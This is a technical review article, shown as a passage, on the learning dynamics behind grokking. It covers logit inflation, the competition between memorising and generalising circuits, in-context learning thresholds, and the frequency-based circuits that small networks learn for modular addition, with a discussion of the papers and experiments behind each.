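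This gives some support to the idea that circuits share inputs, but it comes from comparing networks of different sizes rather than removing parts of one network. The classification also assumes that quanta exist. A token could depend on several quanta that overlap or work in sequence, so the result provides little evidence about whether independent log-odds are being added.

### Inflating the logits

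With unlimited training data, a calibrated network cannot lower its loss by becoming more confident. On a finite training set, however, it may make no mistakes, in which case more confidence does lower its training loss. The three-circuit network gets about one input in 3,400 wrong, so with 1,000 training examples it has about a three in four chance of getting them all right.

Once that happens, the network can lower its training loss by scaling up every logit by the same factor. The training loss starts near 0.0003, and almost all of it comes from about 29 examples on which one circuit is wrong but the other two outweigh it. Doubling the logits cuts the training loss a hundredfold. On new inputs, it raises the loss from 0.00165 to 0.0027, because the rare mistakes add much more loss when the network is more confident in them. The predicted classes don't change, so accuracy stays the same.

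Doubling the logits is also easy. In a network with three layers of weights, no bias terms and the ReLU non-linearity (which replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by c³, so increasing every weight by 26% doubles the logits.

Inflation leaves less to learn from. Let m be the margin, meaning the log-odds that the network gives to the correct answer. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to m has size

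1 / (1 + e^m),

which is simply the probability given to the wrong answer. The slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.01 at 4.6 and about 0.000045 at 10. A new circuit earns its place in the network by moving the logits in the right direction, and at a margin of 10 the reward for doing so is some 11,000 times smaller than at the start of training. The fourth and fifth circuits would cut the loss on new inputs from 0.00165 to 0.00005, but the training set provides hardly any gradient from which to learn them.

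Besides discouraging memorising, weight decay limits how much a network can gain by inflating its logits. Vaintrob suggests that training therefore keeps favouring new circuits, so the network learns more of them and does better on new data. He adds that large logits probably harm complicated general circuits more than less general ones.

Researchers had described part of this mechanism years earlier. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the name "gradient starvation" for cases in which the most frequent feature takes away the gradient that rarer features need. In one experiment, the researchers brightened the dog pictures in a training set and darkened the cat pictures, then tested the trained network on unmodified pictures. The network had learned to classify by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect with points on a plane. When a small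 shift of the points made the two classes separable by horizontal position, a network with 500 hidden units used that and ignored vertical position. Without the shift, it used both. So an adequate first feature can keep a network from learning a second, as the parallel-circuits model requires. Neither result depends on the logits being scaled up after training accuracy reaches 100%.

### Omnigrok and the size of the weights

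Much of the evidence on what happens after that point comes from grokking, a jump to good performance on unseen data long after a network has fitted its training data. Vaintrob cites *Omnigrok*, in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explained the delay by the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). They found that training loss stays low once the norm is large enough, while test loss is lowest in a band of intermediate norms. A network that starts above the band quickly reaches weights that fit the training data, where the gradient almost vanishes, so it stays there without some form of regularisation.

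Weight decay moves it slowly. If the training loss is negligible, the norm shrinks as e^(−γt), where γ is the strength of the decay and t is the training time. Going from a starting norm w₀ to the right norm w_c therefore takes

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ,

so halving the weight decay doubles the wait. On modular addition this inverse relation held across roughly two orders of magnitude. It also held over a narrower range for networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, whose initial weights the researchers had deliberately made nine times too large. With very weak decay, the digit networks generalised sooner than the formula predicts. In a different test, Liu and colleagues held a transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout training on modular addition, and the delay almost disappeared.

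These experiments tie delayed learning to large weights and weak regularisation, but they are poor evidence for logit inflation. The digit networks were trained on squared error, which penalises an output for overshooting its target, so scaling up the logits indefinitely would increase the loss. The main experiments also don't measure logits or count circuits, although Vaintrob mentions *Omnigrok* as an example of networks learning additional circuits after reaching 100% accuracy.

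### Stopping the inflation directly

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about logits much more directly. They trained small networks, mostly on arithmetic modulo 113, with cross-entropy loss and usually without weight decay. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates lined up with the direction that only scales the existing weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions (1 when they coincide) rose as high as 0.9.

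Eventually the margin grows too large for the computer's arithmetic. Computers usually store these numbers in a 32-bit format, which rounds 1 plus a small enough number to 1. Once the margin passes about 16.6, the exponentials of the wrong answers are lost to rounding when added to that of the right answer. The computed probability of the right answer becomes exactly 1 and its gradient becomes exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. In their runs without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, sometimes before accuracy had improved at all. Switching to 64-bit numbers let it improve for longer.

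They then replaced the exponential inside softmax with a function that grows only linearly, which avoids the rounding error. The networks grokked without weight decay, even though their weight norm rose substantially. Grokking therefore does not require a shrinking norm, contrary to what *Omnigrok* might suggest. In other runs they left softmax alone and deleted the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. This removes most of the tendency to inflate the logits, and the networks generalised with almost no delay, one reaching 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Penalising the size of the logits, with no other regularisation, also produced grokking.

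Deleting the scaling component worked, which shows that the remaining gradient still contained a useful signal that ordinary training had followed too slowly. This fits Vaintrob's account and the paper's view that weight decay helps because it pulls against the scaling direction. The phrase "too small to learn" can therefore mislead, because the useful part of the gradient was small relative to the scaling part but not absent.

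The benefits are smaller or absent on more ordinary tasks. Deleting the scaling component raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 60.0% to 62.7%. It made no clear difference on the ten-class version, and accuracy on the larger ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.3% to 69.0%. A small language model also did slightly worse. These baselines already used weight decay, and networks of this kind may never fit their training data perfectly, in which case inflating every logit doesn't lower the loss in the same way.

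### Later tests

Scaling up the weights also scales up the logits, so changing the norm alone can't show which of them delays generalisation. Truong (2026) separated the two in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* by holding the norm of small networks fixed during training on modular addition and dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. For modulus 59, raising the norm by 15% increased the time to generalise from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Restoring the logits to their original size while keeping the norm raised cut this to roughly 5,200 steps, removing 83% of the added delay. For modulus 97, it removed 89%. The time to fit the training data hardly changed, so the smaller logits weren't just speeding up training overall.

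This is the clearest causal evidence that large logits delay generalisation, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and the percentages apply only to small networks at two moduli. Under squared error the norm still caused a delay, about half as large, but the size of the logits didn't explain it. So *Omnigrok*'s results on handwritten digits probably have some other cause.

A penalty on the logits can also cause delayed generalisation. In the simple classifier studied in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026), the unpenalised model overfits permanently, while the penalised model overfits at first and generalises later. The delay grows without limit as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Restraining the logits is enough to change the final solution in this classifier, so the explanation doesn't require circuits.

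Other recent work gives numerical error a larger role. In exact arithmetic, inflation slows down because each increase in the margin weakens the gradient that drives it. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, theory predicts that the weights grow only with the logarithm of training time. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that grokking with cross-entropy would then take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Vaintrob's remark about vanishing updates is, if anything, an understatement in that setting. But real networks often inflate much faster than the theory predicts, and the paper traces the extra growth to rounding. When rounding makes the gradient for the right answer zero but not those for the wrong answers, the imbalance makes the weights grow rapidly and eventually causes sudden spikes in the loss. Computing just the loss with 64-bit numbers removed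 the spikes.

The training algorithm also matters. Most of these experiments use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each update by a running average of the gradient's recent size, so even a gradient of 0.000045 produces a step of nearly full length. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that the steps shrink only when the gradient approaches ε, a small constant that keeps the algorithm from dividing by zero. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, this happens at a margin of about ln(1/ε), or 18.4. The shrinking slope therefore doesn't freeze the network at a margin of 10 under Adam. But most of each step goes into scaling up existing circuits, which can still hold back a new one.

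Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss so that rounding no longer erases the gradient, then trained small networks on modular arithmetic. With strong weight decay the margin levelled off near the predicted 18.4, and without weight decay it kept rising. Weight decay does limit the logits, as Vaintrob said, but at this margin the network gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about one in a hundred million. These networks nevertheless reached 100% accuracy on unseen sums. Some of the benefit that researchers had credited to weight decay was protection from the rounding error. On a harder task without weight decay, the ordinary loss reached 61% test accuracy before a spike cut it to 23%, while the corrected loss reached 85%.

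These experiments show that logit inflation happens, that it can delay or block generalisation, and that several ways of restraining it help on small tasks. None of them measured the number of circuits in a network before and after its logits were stopped from growing, so Vaintrob's further claim, that restraining inflation lets the network learn more parallel circuits, remains a conjecture. So does his suggestion that inflation harms complicated general circuits most. The model does provide a way to test the first conjecture. If a network stayed calibrated while it learned independent circuits with 99% accuracy one after another, its loss on new inputs should fall in steps, by somewhere between fivefold and fiftyfold per circuit once several were in place, and ablating the latest circuit should reverse the latest fall.

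## Adding competition: a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit

In Vaintrob's model, every circuit has learned something that holds for new inputs, so another circuit always helps. A network can also get its training examples right by memorising each one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, modelled a network with a memorising circuit, which is right only on the training examples, and a generalising circuit, which is right on all inputs. The network still adds their logits, but weight decay makes the circuits compete, because each needs large weights to produce large logits. They used the model to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported, and then trained networks to look for them.

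### What grokking is

The model is meant to explain grokking, in which a network becomes accurate on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data, with no change to the data or the training method. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2021 on small algorithmic tasks.

The standard example is addition modulo 113, which has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The network trains on a fraction of them and is tested on the rest. In one run by Varma and colleagues, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, but test loss didn't start to fall until about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

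Weight decay may explain such a late change. A network that is already correct on every training example can still reduce its penalty by producing the same logits with smaller weights.

### Two lookup tables

The model replaces each circuit with a fixed lookup table. For a training question, both tables give a logit of 1 to the right answer and 0 to every other answer. For an unseen question, the generalising table still gives 1 to the right answer, while the memorising table gives 1 to a wrong one. The network's logits are

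o = w_G o_G + w_M o_M,

where o_G and o_M are the outputs of the two tables and training sets the weights w_G and w_M.

On the training data, the tables are like the two copies of one circuit described earlier, so only weight decay determines how to divide the sum w_G + w_M. Here the division is unequal because strengthening one circuit increases the weight-decay penalty more than strengthening the other by the same amount.

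Suppose a circuit needs parameters of norm P to produce logits of size 1. As in the earlier three-layer example, multiplying every parameter of a network with κ layers by c multiplies the output by c^κ. To multiply the output by w, the parameters must therefore grow by a factor of w^(1/κ), and the circuit's norm becomes

w^(1/κ) P.

A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits for the same parameter norm, which in this model means a smaller P.

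The lowest total penalty can be found by shifting a little weight from one table to the other. If κ is below 2, the penalty is lowest when the last unit of weight costs the same in both circuits, which happens when

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

The simulation used κ = 1.2, P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, which makes the exponent 3, so the generalising circuit should end up with eight times the weight of the memorising one. If κ is 2 or more, each extra unit of weight adds no more to the penalty than the one before, so the more efficient circuit gets all the weight. Taken literally, the formula would put every network with at least two layers in that case, and the value 1.2 does not correspond to any real number of layers.

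A separate mechanism sets how fast each circuit learns. Each weight is a product of two subweights, and gradient descent changes each subweight at a rate proportional to the other's value. The first subweight of each pair starts at 0. The second starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one, so w_M initially grows 40,000 times as fast as w_G.

The memorising weight stops growing when the push from the cross-entropy loss balances the weight decay. The same push still acts on the generalising circuit, whose weight is so small that weight decay has a negligible effect on it. Its two subweights make each other grow, and their growth, invisible at first, becomes noticeable around step 2,500. The network then relies less on the memorising circuit, and the network's total norm falls.

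### Removing the ingredients

According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions are enough for grokking: the network has both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Their simulation keeps both circuits throughout and changes the other two conditions one at a time.

| Simulation | P_G and P_M | Starting subweights (generalising, memorising) | Test loss |
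|---|---|---|---|
| All ingredients present | 1 and 2 | 0.005 and 1 | Falls long after training loss |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4 and 2 | 0.005 and 1 | Stays high |
| Both learned at the same speed | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Falls along with training loss |

When the generalising circuit was less efficient, it did not grow during the simulation. The formula above implies that it would eventually get one-eighth of the memorising circuit's weight, far too little to correct the answers to unseen questions.

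The paper presents the simulation as a check that the ingredients are enough to produce grokking, not as a quantitative account of how real networks grok. A real network has to build its circuits, whereas the simulation starts with ready-made tables and adjusts their multipliers. The model assumes that the generalising circuit develops more slowly than the memorising one. Why this happens in real networks is one of the questions the paper leaves open.

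### More data makes memorising costlier

The simulation also assumes that generalising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues explain why it might be by considering what happens when the training set grows by one example. The network needs more parameter norm to fit the new example only if it doesn't already predict it correctly. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same.

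With very few examples, say fewer than five, memorising is probably more efficient than generalising. If it eventually becomes less efficient, there must be a dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, which the paper calls the critical dataset size. (A task with few possible inputs may never reach it, even if the network trains on all of them.) This gives four predictions.

1. A memorising network needs a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits as its dataset grows, and a generalising network does not.
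2. If a network that has grokked continues training on a small enough part of its data, it goes back to memorising and loses its accuracy on unseen questions. The paper calls this ungrokking, and predicts a sharp change in final accuracy around the critical size.
3. The final accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of weight decay.
4. Near the critical size, a network may generalise late but only partly, which the paper calls semi-grokking.

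The third prediction follows because the strength of weight decay multiplies both circuits' penalties equally, and so cancels out of the formula for w_G / w_M. This is the most surprising prediction, since weight decay drives the whole process. Stronger decay reduces both weights and may change how long the transition takes, but it doesn't change which circuit has the smaller penalty.

Ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting. A network usually forgets an old skill while learning something new, but in ungrokking it continues training on fewer questions, all of which it has already answered correctly. Nothing in the cross-entropy loss would require it to change.

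Semi-grokking is a weaker test because the theory allows but does not require it. Equally efficient circuits might share the weight, or training might select one of them. The toy model treats all unseen questions alike, so even when the circuits share the weight, its test accuracy is 0% while w_M is larger and 100% once w_G is larger. Partial accuracy requires logits that vary from question to question, as they do in real networks.

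### The experiments

Varma and colleagues tested the predictions on one-layer transformers, mainly on addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. To get networks that only generalised, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the periodic functions that generalising networks are known to use for modular addition.

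The first prediction held. To produce logits of a given size, memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while the norm of generalising networks didn't depend on the size of the dataset. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones. Networks that contained both circuits shifted steadily towards generalising as the dataset grew, and the ratio between the two circuits' logits changed by six orders of magnitude. That ratio is less certain, because the researchers counted everything outside the periodic functions as memorisation and expected this to understate the memorising circuit.

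To test for ungrokking, they trained networks on all 12,769 questions and then continued training on small subsets. Final accuracy on the removed questions fell sharply from very good to near zero as the subset shrank, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They repeated the test on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and the composition of permutations. Ungrokking was clear in these too, and in most of them the transition did not depend on weight decay.

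Semi-grokking was much harder to find. The time to grok rises very steeply as the dataset shrinks, and small changes in the balance between the circuits have a large effect on accuracy. The researchers therefore trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, a little above their estimate of the critical size. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, and the example the paper highlights reached 83% test accuracy.

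Other runs stayed partly generalised for a long time before improving. One network with 1,532 training examples rose to about 55% test accuracy after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then jumped to 100%. The researchers suspect that it found a more efficient generalising circuit, which took longer to learn. If so, a model with only one generalising circuit is too simple even for modular addition.

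Ungrokking and its independence from the strength of weight decay are the best evidence for the model, because both predictions could easily have been wrong. The exact critical size is less meaningful. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalised stayed at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. The theory compares the efficiency of finished circuits, so it cannot explain why a network's history matters this much. For this reason, the paper's appendix calls the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

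### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it depends on weight decay, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. That would explain why weaker decay makes grokking slower without eliminating it, but they didn't test this suggestion.

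A few weeks later, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that grokking comes from late feature learning and that parameter norm isn't fundamental to it. Early in training, a network can fit its data by recombining its initial features. This is called lazy training, because the network behaves like a linear model and hardly changes its internal representation. It learns features suited to the task only later, so if the initial features were poor, test loss falls late.

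Their counterexample was a two-layer network that grokked addition modulo 23 while its weight norm rose. It was trained by plain gradient descent with no weight decay. They could also control the delay before generalisation by multiplying the network's output by a constant, since a larger constant prolongs lazy training. A small enough constant eliminated the delay on handwritten digits and in a transformer trained on modular addition with cross-entropy and weight decay.

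The counterexample shows that grokking doesn't require competition over parameter norm. But it doesn't test ungrokking, and it uses squared error, whereas the two-circuit theory is about cross-entropy with weight decay. The transformer result is compatible with both accounts, because the smaller output may have made the network learn the generalising circuit sooner, which would remove one of the two-circuit theory's three ingredients. Kumar and colleagues don't predict exactly how much data or time a network needs.

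Other researchers have reported grokking with a rising weight norm, including Prieto and colleagues in their experiments that removed numerical errors. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) is a useful guide to these objections. It cites Golechha, who found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay and concluded that weight norm is correlated with generalisation but does not cause it. It also cites experiments that produced grokking with penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights, in which the ordinary norm often grew. These experiments are a weaker objection to the two-circuit model than they seem, because a circuit can be efficient by a measure other than the ordinary norm, and the theorem behind the division of weight covers a family of norms.

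Some results still point to weight decay. A survey in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) mentions binary and ternary transformers, whose weights take two or three values, that grokked on modular addition only with weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) asks whether a smaller norm helps a network find a general solution, or whether finding one lets the network shrink its weights without losing accuracy. In the two-circuit simulation, the norm falls for the second reason. The 2025 experiments instead point to the effective learning rate, the size of the updates relative to the size of the weights, as the cause of grokking. Weight decay raises this rate by making the weights smaller.

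### Later tests of the critical size

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) looked for the critical size in networks of different widths, again on modular addition. A network with a hidden size of 64 had a critical size of about 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000 to reach similar accuracy. The paper reports semi-grokking in every network, over a range of about 1,000 examples. But its accuracies are averages over 11 random starts, so an intermediate average could also come from a mix of networks that generalised completely and networks that failed to.

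Many researchers use "critical size" to mean the smallest dataset on which a network generalises before the experiment ends, which is easier to measure. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, place it at about 25% of all possible sums. When they trained a network on 20% of the sums modulo 107, it did not generalise within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. They then trained it to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. This time it generalised, even without weight decay, while its norm rose.

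This shows that better training signals can overcome a shortage of data, but not that a network can generalise where memorising is more efficient. Twenty per cent of the sums modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, and some networks in the semi-grokking experiment generalised fully with 1,532, although they trained for millions of steps instead of thousands.

The same problem affects tests of weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10, always with 80% of the data. With no weight decay, 20% of runs grokked. The share rose to 27% and then 90% with stronger decay, and fell to zero at the strongest setting. These results don't necessarily contradict the third prediction, which concerns the final state of a network that has room to learn both circuits. With weak decay, training may end before the transition, and very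 strong decay can prevent the network from learning anything. At the strongest setting, the average of the networks' best test accuracies was 2%, worse than guessing. With only 100 possible sums, the task may also be too small for generalising to become clearly more efficient than memorising.

Time limits matter less if the outcome depends on how quickly the network learns each circuit. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tried to predict the smallest network that groks by comparing how long networks take to memorise and to generalise. When the researchers varied weight decay, they could make this comparison for only 19 of 42 combinations of modulus and weight decay. In those 19 cases, adding the comparison did not improve a prediction based on modulus and weight decay alone. Learning speed has been a much better predictor for a different pair of circuits.

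### A race between two circuits for in-context learning

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. A model can often solve a training task either by using the examples in the prompt or by recalling an answer stored in its weights. Nguyen and Reddy studied these two methods in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), using a task that either method can solve. They generated K random items and gave each one of two labels. Each prompt contained 100 items with their labels, followed by one of those items repeated without its label. The network could find the label in the prompt or memorise all K labels.

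When K was well below 10,000, a small transformer memorised the labels and failed on new items. When K was well above 10,000, it learned to look for the label in the prompt. To test the obvious explanation, that the transformer ran out of room to memorise, Nguyen and Reddy built a minimal model in which one sub-circuit memorises, another reads the prompt, and the network adds their logits. They assume the sub-circuits work independently, so this is a parallel-circuits model with two circuits. As in the two-table model, both sub-circuits give the right answer on the training data, so their evidence overlaps and only one is needed.

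The prompt-reading circuit depends on two numbers: β, how strongly it attends to the matching item, and w, how much the label found there changes the logit. For a prompt of N items, both numbers initially change at a rate proportional to

c / N,

where c is the average probability that the memorising circuit, on its own, gives to the wrong label. As memorisation improves, c shrinks and the other circuit learns more slowly. The circuits therefore compete even though neither uses the other's parameters and the model has no fixed budget of weights. If the network memorises everything first, the prompt-reading circuit never forms.

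The outcome depends on whether the model learns to read the prompt before memorisation uses up the learning signal. Learning to read the prompt takes time proportional to its length, N. Separate experiments on the memorising circuit alone showed that the time available grows roughly as K^0.7, where K is the number of items. The threshold value of K should therefore grow as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. The measured exponent in the original transformer was 1.41. Doubling the prompt length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7.

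The result is impressive for such a simple model because the researchers predicted the exponent from one set of experiments and checked it with another. The memorisation experiments showed that the circuit could memorise as many as 50,000 items given enough time, so limited capacity doesn't explain a threshold near 10,000.

The model also predicts that the time to learn depends exponentially on the starting value of β. Near the threshold, networks that differ only in their random starting weights should either learn to use the prompt fairly soon or never learn to. About 250 runs with K near the threshold split this way. Random labels in the prompt should also help learning, because the more common label is then slightly more likely to be right, and this weak clue pushes w in the useful direction. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every prompt exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more networks failed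 to learn.

Regularisation can later reverse the result. Once the network reads the prompt well, memorisation slows greatly but continues. If the penalty is heavier on the prompt-reading circuit than on the memorising circuit, the network eventually stops reading the prompt. Varma and colleagues had guessed that weight decay would preserve in-context learning, reasoning that in-context learning is the general solution. The two claims are compatible, because in the two-table model increasing the penalty on one circuit has the same effect as increasing its P.

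Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge that capacity may matter in other networks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), from Reddy's group, reports two thresholds as the training data become more varied, and the first depends on learning speed. The paper uses these thresholds to explain why the choice between memorising and generalising seems to depend on which is learned faster in some experiments and on limited capacity in others.

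### Circuits that share parts

Both models keep the two circuits separate. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a network in which the circuits overlap. They trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to label, always from the same class as one of the first two. Each class always had the same label, so the network could also memorise the labels.

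The network first learned to copy the label of the matching character, but later stopped using this method. Its final method was a hybrid that used the memorised pairing to pick the right label, but only from the labels in the prompt. To see which method dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training the network gave the swapped label, and later it gave the one it had memorised.

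The second layer copied a label from the prompt under both methods, and only the first layer changed its role. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, it behaved almost as before, except in versions from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer, the network no longer switched methods.

The shared layer also helped in-context learning emerge. When the pairing changed with every prompt, making memorisation useless, a new network struggled to learn. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid method. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with layers from a network trained only on data that the hybrid method could solve. Layers taken after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences still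 helped, but earlier and later ones did not. A fully developed hybrid method also prevented in-context learning from emerging. The game-theory term for this mixture of cooperation and competition is "coopetition".

Singh and colleagues turned this into a toy model with four vectors, a, b, c and d, whose correct values are A, B, C and D. In-context learning needs a, b and c, while the hybrid method needs d, b and c. The loss is

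(|ABC − abc|² + μ) × |DBC − dbc|² + α|ad|²,

where writing vectors side by side means multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the others. The last term penalises the network for keeping both a and d, as the two methods compete for the first layer. The vectors b and c stand for the shared second layer. Since d has 160 entries and a only 20, the network learns the hybrid method more slowly. But with μ above zero, perfect in-context learning still leaves some loss, so the hybrid method eventually replaces it.

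If μ is zero, the faster method should persist. The researchers reasoned that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, so they made the drawing in the prompt identical to the one the model had to identify. In-context learning then persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer, but that result is less conclusive because, with different drawings, the transformer had not fully lost in-context learning by the end of training.

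The two-table model adds a separate penalty for each circuit, which can be wrong when circuits share parts. If both circuits use the same layer, that layer is penalised only once, and strengthening it for one circuit can reduce the penalty the other adds. Sharing also makes ablation harder to interpret. Removing the second layer of this transformer would disable both methods, and we could not tell how much of the lost accuracy was due to each.

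## Testing the model on networks trained for modular addition

When a network learns to add two numbers modulo p, researchers can predict what each of its parallel circuits should compute. The circuits differ only in their frequency, a whole number k, and one formula gives each circuit's contribution to the logits. Vaintrob thinks researchers can be more certain of this solution than of any other in interpretability.

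### Addition as rotation

Imagine a clock face with 23 positions, numbered 0 to 22. To add b to a, start at a and move b positions clockwise. A circuit with frequency k does this on a clock that turns k times as fast, so the number a sits at an angle of k × a/23 of a full turn. The circuit compares the angle of the sum with the angle of every candidate answer c, and gives c a logit proportional to

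cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

If p is prime, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer. The network adds the cosines from all its frequencies. Because k and p − k give the same cosine, there are eleven different frequencies when p = 23.

For example, 9 + 17 = 26, which is 3 modulo 23. If every frequency has a strength, or amplitude, of 1, these are some of the logits:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Both | All eleven |
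|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.963 | 0.203 | 1.166 | −0.5 |
| 12 or 17 | −0.776 | 0.963 | 0.187 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.037 higher than its neighbours. Softmax gives it a probability of 9%, compared with 4% for a random guess. Frequency 5 separates 3 clearly from 2 and 4 but hardly at all from 12 and 17. No wrong candidate is very close to 3 on both clocks, so with both frequencies the smallest gap is 0.83. With all eleven frequencies, the gap is 11.5 and the probability of the right answer is 99.98%.

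The gap between the correct answer and any one wrong candidate is the sum of the frequencies' contributions, just as log-odds add in the parallel-circuits model. Each frequency adds 1.05 on average. The gap to the runner-up grows less regularly because the runner-up changes. Two frequencies give a gap of 0.18 to 0.83, depending on which two they are.

Several frequencies also need less total amplitude than one. To give the right answer 99% probability, a single frequency needs an amplitude of about 143, whereas eleven frequencies of equal amplitude need about 0.67 each, or 7.4 in total. Weight decay should therefore favour using several.

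### What trained networks contain

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered this algorithm from small transformers that had grokked modular addition. The first layer represents each number by cosines and sines at a few frequencies. The network then combines these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using identities such as

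cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and the last layer compares the result with every candidate. Ablations supported this account. The researchers could also watch the circuit form before test accuracy rose, so the sudden jump in accuracy hid a more gradual change inside the network.

Later papers dispute the details of the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to the training settings or starting weights could lead to a different algorithm, and that one network could run several in parallel. In their "pizza" algorithm, unlike the "clock" algorithm, the strength of each frequency depends on the difference between the two inputs, through the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) argues that the two architectures associated with these algorithms implement the same one. The dispute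 matters less for the parallel-circuits model, because both formulas add up contributions from separate frequencies.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network with 512 hidden neurons and p = 23. Most of the experiments trained the network on all 529 possible questions, which made the learned weights easier to read but left no unseen questions to test it on.

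Each neuron had learned a single frequency. Its input weights followed a cosine wave across the numbers 0 to 22, and its output weights followed another wave of the same frequency. The output wave's phase (how far it is shifted along) was always twice the input wave's phase. All eleven frequencies were present, with an average of about 47 neurons each. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, and all the neurons had similar strengths.

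The even spread matters because a single neuron is a poor guide to the answer. He and colleagues worked out its contribution for a network that squares the input to each neuron. If the neuron has frequency k and input phase φ, its contribution to candidate c is proportional to

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) × [ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + 2 cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) + cos(2πk(a + b + c)/p + 4φ) ].

Only the first term in the brackets consistently favours the right answer. The others depend on the phase and cancel when the network adds up many neurons with evenly spread phases. He and colleagues call this majority voting, although the network adds the strengths of the votes instead of counting them. Networks they built by hand with phases covering only a fifth of the circle had a loss of 4.82, worse than the 3.14 for giving every answer the same probability.

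The factor in front of the brackets doesn't depend on the phase, so spreading the phases cannot remove it. This factor makes each frequency weak for certain pairs of inputs. For example, frequency 1 falls to about 0.5% of its full strength when the inputs differ by 11 or 12. Other frequencies are weak for other differences, so every pair has at least one frequency that isn't weak.

This factor also creates false peaks. After the phase terms cancel, multiplying out the rest gives

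½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + ¼ cos(2πk(2a − c)/p) + ¼ cos(2πk(2b − c)/p).

The first part peaks at the right answer, and the other two peak at 2a and 2b. An ideal indicator function would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. The network approximates this function, but with two extra peaks, each half as high as the true one. For 9 + 17, the extra peaks are at 18 and 11. The right answer still has the largest logit on every question, and with large enough logits its probability can get as close to 1 as desired.

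The trained network used the ReLU non-linearity, while the formula assumes squaring. To check whether this simplification mattered, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares, absolute values or fourth powers, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, when the neurons cubed their inputs or passed them on unchanged. The network therefore relies on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does.

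### How each neuron gets one frequency

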